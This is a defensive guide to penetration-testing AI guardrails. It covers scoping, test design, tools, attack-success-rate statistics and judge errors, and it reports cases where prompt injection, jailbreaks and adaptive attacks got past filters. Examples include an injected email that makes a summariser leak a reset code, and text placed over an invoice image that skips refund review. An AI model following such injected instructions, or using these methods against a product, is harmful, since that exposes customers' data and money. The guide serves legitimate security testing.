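In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and waive some restrictions in its terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them. These promises cover only AI systems the organisation owns or controls. If the shoe shop adopted the safe harbour, its support might help a researcher in a dispute with the model's provider, but the provider itself would not have promised anything.

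The protection also depends on good faith. HackerOne excludes research done for extortion and advises researchers to ask about borderline conduct before they begin. Companies and researchers can still disagree afterwards, as Eurostar did with the researchers who reported flaws in its chatbot. Microsoft has a separate legal safe harbour for good-faith work under its bounty programmes.

### Limiting harm during a test

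Even when testers have permission to attempt a bypass, its output may still be unsafe to produce or share. They can often avoid this problem by using a harmless request that tests the same guardrail. Antivirus testers do the same with the EICAR file, a harmless file that antivirus programs are built to detect. Microsoft lists using the EICAR file among the tests it encourages.

For example, the shoe shop could tell a test copy of its chatbot never to mention purple laces, and the testers could try to make it mention them. It could also add an invented customer to a copy of its order system and see whether her address leaks. These are good tests of business and security limits because the rule about laces is in the same system prompt as the rule about discounts, and the invented record has the same access controls as a real one.

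Stand-ins are much less useful for testing safety limits. The provider didn't train the model to refuse questions about laces, and a filter for weapons would let them through. To test those guardrails, testers have to send requests that the model ought to refuse. They can limit how much dangerous material the test produces by using a short, agreed list of questions and capping the length of replies. Cao and colleagues stopped each reply after 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, which was usually enough to tell whether the model was complying.

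Testers should also stop once they have shown that a bypass works. Microsoft forbids any use of a vulnerability beyond the first proof of concept. Anyone who accidentally reaches data they have no right to see must stop, notify Microsoft, delete the data and not share it. This also matters legally because, according to HackerOne, some privacy laws leave it unclear what counts as a reportable data breach.

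If a company's chatbot reveals a real customer's address, one instance is enough to report, and further attempts would only expose more people. Testers still need to find out how often the attack works, and they can do this by repeating it against invented records.

The transcripts need protection too, since they may contain dangerous answers, personal data and a method that still works. Anthropic and OpenAI both require participants in their private programmes to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement bars participants from revealing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. This secrecy makes it harder for criminals to copy the method, but other companies whose models have the same weakness may not learn about it.

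The shoe shop has a smaller version of the same problem. Its developers need the exact steps to reproduce a finding, but an attacker could use the same steps until the flaw is fixed. The testers could give the full transcript only to the people fixing it, and send the managers a summary that leaves out the working input and any harmful answer.

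## How is a guardrail assessment carried out?

Once the testers have permission, a guardrail assessment goes through roughly the same stages as any other penetration test. The testers agree on a scope with the client, map the product, choose and run tests, confirm and report their findings, and then test the fixes. The main difference is in test design, because a language model's replies vary and there is seldom one right answer.

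### Agreeing on forbidden outcomes

The client first has to name the outcomes it wants to rule out. The shoe shop might choose three: a customer sees someone else's order, the shop pays a refund that no employee approved, or the chatbot promises a discount. Testers can check for each of these, but not for whether the chatbot "behaves safely", because two people could read the same reply and disagree.

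Testers disagree on what belongs on the list. The 44CON conference talk *Another Prompt Bites the Dust* (2025) presents a method developed over two years of time-limited penetration tests. The method concentrates on conventional security harms, such as stolen data and outages, rather than unsafe conversations. That focus suits a tool that summarises invoices for accountants. A client with a public chatbot may also worry about insults, so it should say whether it wants both kinds of test.

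The testing firm Anvil Secure examines the client's model configuration and software but not the cloud provider's infrastructure (Damiris, 2026, *How We Test AI*). The tester and the client also need to agree on how much traffic the product can handle, since an automated test can send thousands of messages.

OWASP AI Exchange recommends setting minimum coverage at this stage: which parts to test, how deeply, and with how many inputs. The final report should list whatever the testers didn't reach. Otherwise, if a ten-day test never covered refunds, readers could assume that refunds had passed.

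### Mapping the product and its guardrails

Damiris has testers record the model's provider, version and update schedule, then everything the model can read, write, run or trigger. If the shop's chatbot also reads product reviews, anyone who can post a review can send text to the model, so the testers need to plant instructions in reviews too.

The testers then identify the guardrails meant to stop an attacker from reaching each forbidden outcome. NVISO suggests looking at where text enters the product, where the product processes it, and where the result comes out. For the shoe shop, the plan might look like this.

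| Forbidden outcome | Guardrails in the way | Evidence of a bypass |
|---|---|---|
| A customer sees someone else's order | Lookup tool's ownership check, output filter | An invented customer's address in a reply |
| The shop pays an unapproved refund | Employee approval | A payment in the test copy of the order system |
| The chatbot promises a discount | System prompt, output filter | A price below the list price in a reply |

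Donato Capitella, a consultant at the security firm Reversec, argues in *Every Guardrail Everywhere All at Once* (2026) for testing the whole application instead of the model alone, because guardrails at different stages affect one another. A weakness in the model may not matter if a later check stops the harmful action, and a harmless-looking reply may cause trouble when another part of the product reuses it. OWASP AI Exchange therefore has testers send their inputs through the production filters, using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as the live product.

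Testers also need to test some guardrails separately. If the chatbot declines to look up a stranger's order, the testers haven't learned whether the tool's ownership check works, because the model never called the tool. They can find out by sending a request directly to the tool. Before attacking any control, they should confirm that it works on ordinary requests, because a lookup tool that was broken for everyone would seem to resist every attack.

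### Choosing tests from the OWASP guide

The OWASP AI Testing Guide gives testers a common list of tests to choose from. Version 1 has 32 tests, divided into four layers that correspond to parts of an AI product. Judging by their titles, 12 of the tests directly concern guardrails.

| Layer | Number of tests | Tests that concern guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Prompt injection, indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leaks, unsafe outputs, limits on agents' behaviour, system prompt disclosure, toxic output |
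| Model | 7 | Evasion attacks, goal alignment |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Plugin boundary violations, capability misuse |
| Data | 5 | Data theft while the product is running |

Evasion attacks belong in the table because they use altered inputs to fool a classifier, such as a content filter. Most of the remaining tests cover other problems, such as biased answers, model theft, and outsiders finding out whether a particular person's data was used in training.

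For each test, according to the security blog Hacker Noob Tips, testers define an objective, run the test, interpret the response and recommend a repair. The guide helps testers avoid forgetting a whole type of failure, but they still have to decide what an objective such as "sensitive data leak" means for a shoe shop.

Running all 32 tests would still leave gaps. One test covers fine-tuning poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training examples. Harmless examples can also accidentally weaken refusals, but no test title mentions this or the wrongful blocking of harmless messages. OWASP AI Exchange covers wrongful blocking under "positive testing", which means checking that the product still behaves correctly for ordinary users.

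The guide's leaders have since adjusted it for agents. In a training course outline, Morana and Meucci (2026) kept the four layers but renamed the first "Application & Agent Testing".

### Why ordinary test scripts fit badly

Software developers normally test a program by giving it an input and comparing the output with the correct one. NVISO gives the example of a function that calculates a discount. If the discount on 100 should be 10, a script can check for exactly 10 and report any other answer as a fault.

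A request to summarise meeting notes has no single correct answer. One run might produce three bullet points and the next might produce two paragraphs, and both could be good. A script that compared them with a model answer would reject acceptable replies. It could also accept a summary that looked right but included a confidential figure.

The same input can also pass on one run and fail on the next, because the model usually picks each token partly at random. Suppose an attack on the shop's chatbot works once in ten tries on average. A single test would miss it 90% of the time, and ten tests would miss it about 35% of the time. Developers can use fixed settings to reduce the randomness and make tests easier to repeat. But NVISO warns that the model can still break the rules under those settings, and customers may not be using them.

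NVISO's solution is to set limits on behaviour and test them. The shop needs to establish that no reply contains another customer's address. A script can check this however the chatbot phrases its replies, so the shop doesn't need to predict every acceptable reply about boots. Ordinary scripts still work for testing the conventional software around the model, such as logins and caps on the number of messages.

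### The email summariser

Capitella demonstrates this approach in *Spikee*, published on the website of the security company WithSecure. The demonstration uses a small webmail product in which a language model summarises a user's inbox. One email in the inbox contains a password reset code.

Capitella set a single goal before preparing any attacks. An email from an outsider had to make the model put a link in its summary that would send the reset code to the attacker. This kept the test small. Capitella argues that sending thousands of generic attacks would be slow and expensive, and many would have had nothing to do with summarising email.

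A tool called spikee then generated 60 versions of the outsider's email. All of them contained the same ordinary office message and the same planted instruction, but they differed in the wording around the instruction and in how they separated it from the rest of the text. The product summarized each version together with two genuine emails. Software searched each summary for a marker, a piece of text that should appear only if the model had followed the instruction.

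The marker appeared in 19 of the 60 summaries. That is enough to establish that the weakness exists, but it is harder to say what can be concluded from the rate. The results also show why testers vary their attacks. Seven of the 15 styles of wording used in the emails never worked, so someone who had tried only one of those seven by hand could have concluded that the product was safe.

Client work is usually more complicated than the demonstration. The demonstration product had no content filter or system prompt, so its only guardrail was whatever the model had learned in training. The analysis also covers just one result for each email. A client engagement would normally repeat the attacks and include some that adapt to the product's replies, which spikee's attacks did not do in the demonstration.

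### What the open tools do and miss

Spikee is one of several free tools that testers use to send attacks and check the results. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes the basic design these tools share. One component supplies the attacks, either from a fixed list or by having a model write them. Another checks whether each attack succeeded, by searching the reply for preset words and patterns or by having a model judge it.

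Spikee, which Reversec Labs now develops, tests applications and guardrails against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Its main strength is that testers can customise it for a particular product, as Capitella did for the inbox. It depends on the tester to choose a goal that matters.

Nvidia's garak sends a large collection of known attacks to a model and produces a detailed log of the replies. It is useful for quickly checking a model for weaknesses that have already been published. *garak* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, explains that it does not cover problems in the wider system, such as poor access controls. It would not detect that the shop's lookup tool fails to check who owns an order. When the paper was published, the tool's attacks were also only in English.

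Microsoft's PyRIT is a kit for building attacks. One model can converse with the target while another judges each reply and decides whether to continue, and testers can rewrite the instructions for both models. This makes PyRIT better suited to gradual escalation than a fixed list of prompts. It also takes testers more work, and the version that Brokman and colleagues examined had no formal report format.

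Promptfoo can check the quality of an application's answers as well as attack the application, so a development team can use it throughout a project. OpenAI has announced that it is acquiring Promptfoo's developer, which promises to maintain the open-source version and continue supporting other providers' models. Even so, a client that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a rival's should know about the acquisition.

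OWASP AI Exchange reviewed garak, PyRIT and promptfoo in 2024 and credited none of them with testing for data disclosure. They may have improved since, but someone still has to configure any tool to flag the shop's confidential records and to treat a discount as serious.

The tools also make mistakes when judging replies. Brokman and colleagues labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand and compared their labels with the decisions of four tools, including garak and PyRIT. Garak's error rate in detecting successful attacks reached 37% in the worst case. PyRIT, which uses a model as the judge, was the most reliable of the four but still made errors. The study tested late 2024 versions, so the exact figures are out of date. Testers should still read the replies that a tool counts as successes and a sample of those it counts as failures.

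### Testing by hand or by machine

Testing firms disagree about how much of this work people should do. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* describes a "primarily manual approach", and Anvil Secure combines manual testing with partly automated tools. Dreadnode, which builds automated testing systems, argues for much less manual testing.

Dreadnode has the largest set of evidence. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 of the company's online hacking challenges. Users solved 69.5% of the challenges they attempted with some automation and 47.6% of those they attempted only by hand.

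The gap probably overstates the benefit of automation. Users chose their own methods, and people who can program an attack on a chatbot may also be better at manual attacks. The researchers also had to guess which sessions were automated. They began by labelling any session of ten or fewer messages as manual and any session of more than 1,000 as automated, so a person who gave up after three messages would generally count as a failed manual attempt.

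On some challenges that required creative reasoning, people who succeeded by hand often did so about five times faster than those who used automation. In 187 of the 347 cases that involved automation, the user also worked by hand. These mixed attempts succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for purely automated ones, but people may have started mixing methods when a challenge proved difficult.

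In those challenges, people mostly automated their attacks with their own software. *AIRTBench* (2025), also from Dreadnode, tested AI agents that attack on their own. One challenge was solved by only 6% of people, but three models solved it, each in under 20 minutes. On another, 99 of 444 people succeeded and no model has a recorded solution. The models date from early 2025 or before, so agents would probably do better now.

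*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dreadnode, 2026) describes a system that builds attacks from goals a tester writes in plain language. Dreadnode estimates that this automation can reduce weeks of work to hours. The system pursued 68 goals against Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours, with a success rate of around 85%, and classified 232 findings as critical. It plausibly saves programming time, which is valuable to a client who pays by the day. But the target was a public model with no product around it, and a client would still need someone to check the critical findings before its developers acted on them.

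OpenAI's assessment of automated testing has become more favourable. The company had earlier written that automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to invent new ones that didn't work. By December 2025 it was using trial and error to train a model to attack its own browser agent. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that this attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human testing. In July, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a successor, GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained against defending models that also improved during training.

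This is good evidence that software can now find new attacks as well as repeat old ones. It applies less directly to a hired penetration tester, because OpenAI can run as many simulated attacks on its own models as its computers allow. The tester may have ten days, a traffic limit and a product that no one has built a simulator for.

Dreadnode's challenges also gave every attacker a definite goal and a reliable signal of success. A client's product often has neither until someone decides which outcomes matter, such as an unapproved refund, and works out where the records would show them. People are still needed to do this and to notice odd features that no one mentioned in the scope. Software is much better than people at trying 200 slight variations of the same idea. Mulla and colleagues recommend a similar division of labour, although their employer has an interest in automation.

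### Confirming, reporting and retesting

A chatbot's reply is weak evidence of what the product did. The shop's chatbot might write that it has issued a refund without calling the refund tool, or it might make up an address. The testers therefore need to check the order system for a payment and compare any leaked address with the invented customer's record. In Capitella's demonstration, the marker proved that the link was in the summary. Confirming a theft would have required checking that the code in the link was correct and had reached the attacker's server.

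Automatic checks can also raise false alarms. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of asking a chatbot for someone's phone number and searching the reply for any series of digits. At the shoe shop, that search would also match order numbers, prices and boot sizes. A better check would search the reply for the phone number listed in the invented customer's record.

The testers should also find out whether anyone noticed the attack. If the product raised an alert and an employee could have stopped the refund in time, the client may be able to accept a risk that it otherwise couldn't.

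Each finding should include the usual reproduction steps and severity rating, along with the number of attempts and successes, the model version and settings, and the effect the testers confirmed. Without these added details, a developer who tries the steps once and sees nothing happen may dismiss the finding.

After the client makes repairs, the testers run the successful attacks again. They should include new variations, because a developer may have blocked only the wording in the report. Capitella suggests comparing success rates before and after a repair, which works only if both tests use the same attacks. The testers should also send ordinary messages to check that the chatbot will still discuss returns.

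The client can automate much of the later retesting. In *Automating Generative AI Guidelines*, a paper for the security training organisation SANS Institute, Wilson (2025) found that automated tests during the build stage can check how well a product's defences against prompt injection work. The shop could run such tests whenever it edits the system prompt or changes the model. It would need to keep adding new attacks, and to hire testers again when the chatbot gained a new tool or data source, since the old tests would not cover it.

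## How is success measured, and what does a low rate prove?

Testers often summarize a guardrail assessment as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal. The rate depends on the goal, the prompts, the number of tries allowed and the judge who decides which attempts succeeded. Changing any of these can turn a low rate into a high one, even if the product stays the same.

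### What the percentage counts

In March 2025, Pangea, a company that sells guardrails, ran a contest in which more than 800 players tried to make a chatbot reveal secret phrases. Pangea's *Defending Against Prompt Injection* (2025) reports 329,937 prompts in 239,742 attempts, each a whole chat session. Players succeeded in 3,095 attempts, or 1.3%.

The contest had 11 levels in three virtual rooms. In Room One's five levels, the only guardrails were instructions in the system prompt, and players got past them in 2.7% of attempts. Pangea reports 7% for the same room because it averages the five levels' success rates, giving each level equal weight. The rate per attempt is lower because players made most of their attempts on the hardest level, where only 0.4% succeeded. If success is measured by player instead, the rate is 19%, the share of players who beat all five levels.

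Research papers often count goals met instead of successful attempts. Suppose testers try ten forbidden requests 20 times each and succeed once on each of five requests. They succeeded in 2.5% of attempts but met 50% of their goals, and a paper could call either figure the attack success rate.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how giving one method more tries than another can make a comparison meaningless. One research team had reported that its jailbreak worked on 89% of requests, against 31% for an older method. But for each request, the team had picked the most promising of 392 replies from its own method and generated only one with the older method. If each try has even a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

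The choice of prompts also affects the measured success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that other researchers had used as examples of harmful ones. They judged that answering only one of the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. The test would count helpful answers to those two as successful attacks, even though the policy allows them.

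The same model can have very different attack success rates in different products. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 prompt injection attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical desktop without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt.

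Providers also publish different measurements. VentureBeat compared safety documents and found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.8 after several different numbers of attempts, while OpenAI reported a single score for GPT-5.5 against known attacks. A company could not use those figures to rank the two models.

### Repeating the same attempt

Pangea warns that a prompt injection can fail 99 times in a row and then succeed on the 100th try with identical text. Those numbers are illustrative, not measured, but NCC Group, a security testing firm, demonstrates an injection that fails at first and works when the tester repeats the same input. Joey Melo, the penetration tester who won Pangea's contest, reran successful prompts and rated their reliability from "very low" to "very high".

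If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that n tries all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300. At that same p, 99 tries would all fail 37% of the time.

Real attempts don't exactly follow the formula for independent tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the tries had been independent, the rates would have been 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

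The likely reason is that some cases are much harder than others. If five of 100 attacks always worked and the other 95 never did, the rate would stay at 5% however often a tester repeated them. Extrapolating from a single try can therefore overstate the risk from simple repetition, and it can also understate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how often repeating a harmful request produces a harmful answer without any jailbreak. They sent 50 harmful requests to a small version of Llama 2, an old open-weight model. With one reply per request, the model complied with none of them. With 100 replies per request, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half the requests. The researchers also read the replies informally and put the share at 42%.

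Some published jailbreaks may succeed largely because testers try them many times. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 a set of plain requests, without any jailbreak, and repeated each one up to 50 times using a setting that makes replies more random. They succeeded on 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though a different judge scored the replies. Testers can check for this effect by repeating the plain request as many times as they repeat the attack.

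### What a result of zero rules out

If testers make 60 independent tries and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be 4.9%, because at that rate 60 failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time. The 4.9% figure is the upper limit at 95% confidence, found by solving (1 − p)^60 = 0.05 for p. Dividing three by the number of tries gives nearly the same answer.

| Independent tries | Chance of at least one success if the true rate is 1% | Highest true rate consistent with no successes, at 95% confidence |
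|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 60 | 45% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 95% | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 0.1% |

In Capitella's test of an email summariser, 19 of 60 planted instructions (32%) worked, with a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 44%. That interval is valid only if the 60 emails were a random sample of the attacks the product will face, but they came from a hand-picked list of wording styles, seven of which never worked. If each style appeared equally often, leaving out those seven would have produced 19 successes in 32 tries, or 59%, against the same product.

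A larger problem is that an attacker may use something that isn't on the list. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test of an automatic safety check in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each and reported an attack success rate of 0.00%. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for that product, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

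If the firm's 720 runs had been independent and random, they would have ruled out any rate above 0.4%. Treating the ten runs of each scenario as a single try raises that limit only to 4.1%. Rehberger's result is far above both limits but doesn't contradict the firm's, because the limits apply to attacks like those in the firm's sample and Rehberger used a different kind of attack.

Willison (2026) made the same point about 6,000 failed attempts in June. Willison thought newer models were much harder to attack, but still advised against using them where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attack might succeed.

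### Who judges the replies

If the shoe shop's chatbot pays an unapproved refund, the testers can confirm it in the order system. It is harder to decide whether a reply contains harmful information that someone could use. Reading thousands of replies takes a long time, so researchers usually leave the decision to software.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues compared three automated judges on eight attacks against three small models. One attack translated requests into languages that are rare in training data. The share of these attacks counted as successes was 96.0% for a judge that checked only for refusal phrases, 62.7% for a trained classifier, and 2.7% for a model that assessed how specific and convincing each answer was. When the researchers read 50 of the final replies from one model, they found that 31 neither refused nor helped, but translated the request back into English.

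No judge was the strictest on every attack. On another attack, the trained classifier counted no successes in 150 cases, while the model that assessed the answers counted 56.

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. The best, JADES, matched the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other. It wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. JADES's developers had created one of the sets, which may have favoured it, but it came first on both.

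A judge can have high overall accuracy and still be wrong about many of the successes it reports. JailbreakBench's judge correctly classified 85.5% of the replies in Mu's second set, but more than a third of the replies it marked as successful attacks were failures. Most attacks in that set had failed, so the judge had many chances to produce false positives, as a content filter does when most of the messages it screens are harmless.

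*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. People labelled 6,642 replies that one automated judge had marked as successful attacks. They considered only 1,437 of these replies (22%) harmful by the paper's counts, although its text swaps the percentages. Four other judges did little better than chance, including the HarmBench classifier, which had been right 88.3% of the time on Mu's first set.

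The difference probably comes from the choice of replies. By starting with replies that a judge had already marked as successes, the researchers left out nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. Their result is a good reason to check apparent successes by hand, but it doesn't mean that automated judges get half of all replies wrong.

Judge errors can also make equally vulnerable products look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected reported rate as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge detects, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two chatbots, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. If the judge detects 90% of successes and miscounts 30% of failures on the first chatbot, the expected reported rate is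 60%. If it detects 76% of successes and miscounts 16% of failures on the second, the expected reported rate is 46%.

Low success rates are especially sensitive to false positives. Suppose the true rate is 1% and the judge detects 90% of successes but wrongly counts 5.8% of failures as successes. The expected reported rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.058 × 99%, or 6.6%, and about six out of seven reported successes are mistakes. A judge would probably make fewer such mistakes if most of the failures were plain refusals.

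More tries give the judge more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly marks 1% of failed replies as successes, and its errors are independent, 100 failed tries per goal will produce at least one false success for about 63% of the goals. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that an attack based on heavy repetition had the highest success rate in one comparison but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's mistakes.

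### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

A fixed test uses the same list of known attacks on every product, so a guardrail may score well partly because it was trained on similar attacks. In an adaptive test, the attacker studies the guardrail, tries an attack, and uses the result to choose the next one.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

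| Approach | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting | Above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI | Above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | Above 90% |
| | Model Armor | Above 90% |
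| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checks that rely on information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the design |

The reported attack success rate against MetaSecAlign was 2% on a fixed benchmark, compared with 96% in the adaptive test. When Nasr and colleagues ran that benchmark's attacks themselves against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, success rates were as low as 1%.

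The researchers used four attack methods: two kinds of machine learning, an evolutionary search and human testers. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successes by hand to rule out judge errors. A defence failed the test if any method beat it, since a real attacker would need only one.

An online contest with more than 500 participants produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. On a selected group of cases, an evolutionary search program succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one person succeeded in every case. This compares one program with the combined efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical tester is better than the software.

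Security researchers normally assume that an attacker knows how a defence works, so that its strength doesn't depend on secrecy. Nasr and colleagues argue that work on language models had neglected this principle. Computer vision researchers had already gone through the same cycle of publishing defences that looked strong against weak attacks and were soon broken by others.

The study has limits as evidence about commercial products. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. Their search also used the filters' confidence scores, which a product might hide. The tests used different benchmarks, so PIGuard's lower attack success rate (71%, compared with 76% for MELON) doesn't establish that it is the stronger defence.

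The researchers mostly tested each defence separately, whereas a company might combine a filter with refusal training and limits on tools. They report that their attacks also got past combinations of filters, but that provides little evidence about tool permissions. A defence that fails against a determined attacker can still be useful, and the researchers recommend filters for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

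### Adaptive tests since October 2025

Later studies tested whether the result depended on giving attackers generous access or on using old models. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) retested seven of the 12 defences with attackers who could see only what the product did. According to the paper, a defence chosen for its score on fixed attacks can fail against adaptive ones. The paper proposes a new defence, so its researchers had an interest in finding faults in the old ones.

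*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The researchers tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful goals and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Attacks that disguised the request in a fixed way almost always failed, and most successes came from adaptive attacks. Requiring four votes should have removed many errors made by individual judges, but not errors that the judges shared.

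*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) measures how the attacker's budget changes the result. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker and the most resistant model in the study. The attacker's success rate against it rose from 13% with 150 queries to 34% with the full budget.

The measured success rate also depended on which attack was used. On 80 scenarios from a standard benchmark, an existing automated attack succeeded twice, while the researchers' attack succeeded six times with only 25 queries. Testing with only the existing attack would have given a rate of 2.5% instead of 7.5%.

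An adaptive test can still miss attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine set-ups with an attacking model that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every set-up that relied on the tested model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. With a separate check on the output, nothing leaked in 15,000 attacks, but this result applies to only one attacker and one set of secrets. Some players in Pangea's contest got past output filters designed to remove the secret phrase.

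Providers now publish some results from adaptive attacks. Anthropic gave an internal attacker 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments. It reports that the attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Each figure is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so chance would shift the 1.4% by only about half a percentage point. How closely Anthropic's attacker resembles a real one is a much larger uncertainty. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a rate of about 1% as still a meaningful risk.

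OpenAI's newer figures also depend on where the attack comes from. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker and against 3.77% of indirect attacks. Neither figure is the probability of a breach in a real product, which also depends on how often attackers try and what the model can do.

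### What a ten-day test can establish

One confirmed success proves that the version the testers examined has a weakness. If the shop's chatbot reveals an invented customer's address once in 500 tries, the shop has a fault to fix, even though the success rate is only 0.2%. An attacker who can easily try thousands of times would probably find it too.

A short retest can also measure whether a repair helped against the original attacks, if the number of tries and the judge stay the same. This works even if the attacks were hand-picked, because the comparison measures a change on that same list.

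If no attempt succeeds, the client has learned that these testers could not get through with the methods and time they had. Their skill may matter more than the number of attempts. In the last room of Pangea's contest, only one of 32,069 attempts succeeded, and it was Melo's, after two days of methodical work. A firm that sent thousands of standard prompts could easily have reported no successes, while one that employed Melo might have found the weakness within a ten-day test.

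The client can make those days more useful by telling the testers how the guardrails work, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human testing. This saves the testers from spending half their time working out the design. The report should then give the success rate after different numbers of tries and the number of distinct attacks, because 60 small variations of one idea are much weaker evidence than 60 unrelated attacks.

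Testers can verify some guardrails by reading the code instead of relying on a success rate. For example, they can confirm that a shop's order lookup tool checks who owns an order on every request.

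## What can a bypass lead to?

The harm a bypass can cause depends largely on what the model is allowed to do. If a chatbot can only write text, the worst result is a bad answer. If it can also read customer records or pay refunds, the same trick may give an attacker the records or the money.

Most published cases come from testers and researchers, who showed that an effect was possible and then reported it. Criminals have also done harm through AI products, but fewer of those cases are public, and some did not require tricking a model.

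### Unsuitable or false answers

One of Cobalt's clients, an educational software company, had built an AI tutor for students. Cobalt's testers used carefully worded messages to get past the tutor's instructions and content filters, and it discussed subjects unsuitable for its users, including human reproduction. Cobalt recommended stricter checks on messages and replies, and a system prompt that better resists manipulation.

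The harm in this case is fairly small, because the reply went only to the person who had worked to get it and the same explanation would be a normal biology lesson for older students. The company's main risk is that a parent or journalist sees the conversation.

Kroll's pharmacy chatbot gave wrong drug information after testers bypassed its content filter. It seems to have had little more agency than the tutor, but its mistakes could matter much more because customers may act on them. Customers have good reason to trust the chatbot because it normally cites the fact sheets behind its answers. Kroll warns of risks to users and legal trouble for the pharmacy, but doesn't describe a repair.

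The danger also depends on who receives the false answer. If an attacker has to type the attack into the chat, the answer goes to the attacker, who already knows it is false. Other customers would be at risk if an attacker could plant instructions in material the chatbot uses to answer everyone, such as the fact sheets. Kroll doesn't report that its testers managed this.

### Exposed data

A financial technology company had given a language model access to transactions and user information to help detect fraud. Cobalt's testers used prompt injection to make the model reveal fragments of personal information and the names of database tables and columns that hold customer accounts and transactions. An attacker can use those names to decide what to ask for next, although the names themselves harm nobody directly.

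Cobalt's recommended fixes included limiting the model to the data fields it needs and restricting its output. Limiting the fields is more dependable because the model can't reveal data it never receives. An output filter would have to recognise every way the model might write the same information.

Another of Cobalt's clients had a financial data analysis tool that denied direct requests for restricted data. A tester led it through intermediate steps until it retrieved information and performed actions outside its intended scope. Cobalt distinguishes this from a simple failure of access control because the tester manipulated the model's decisions. But those decisions mattered only because the tool had wider permissions than its purpose required. Cobalt's recommendations therefore include narrower permissions for each connected tool, stricter isolation, and changes to how the model handles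 a conversation.

### Unapproved payments and password resets

In Kroll's refund case, text placed over an invoice image let a claim skip manual review. This is more serious for the client because the system could pay money without involving an employee. One false claim might cost a shop little, but an attacker could submit many before anyone noticed.

The same model read the customer's image and decided whether a person needed to check it, so anyone who could mislead the model about the invoice could also avoid the review. Kroll does not describe a fix for this case either.

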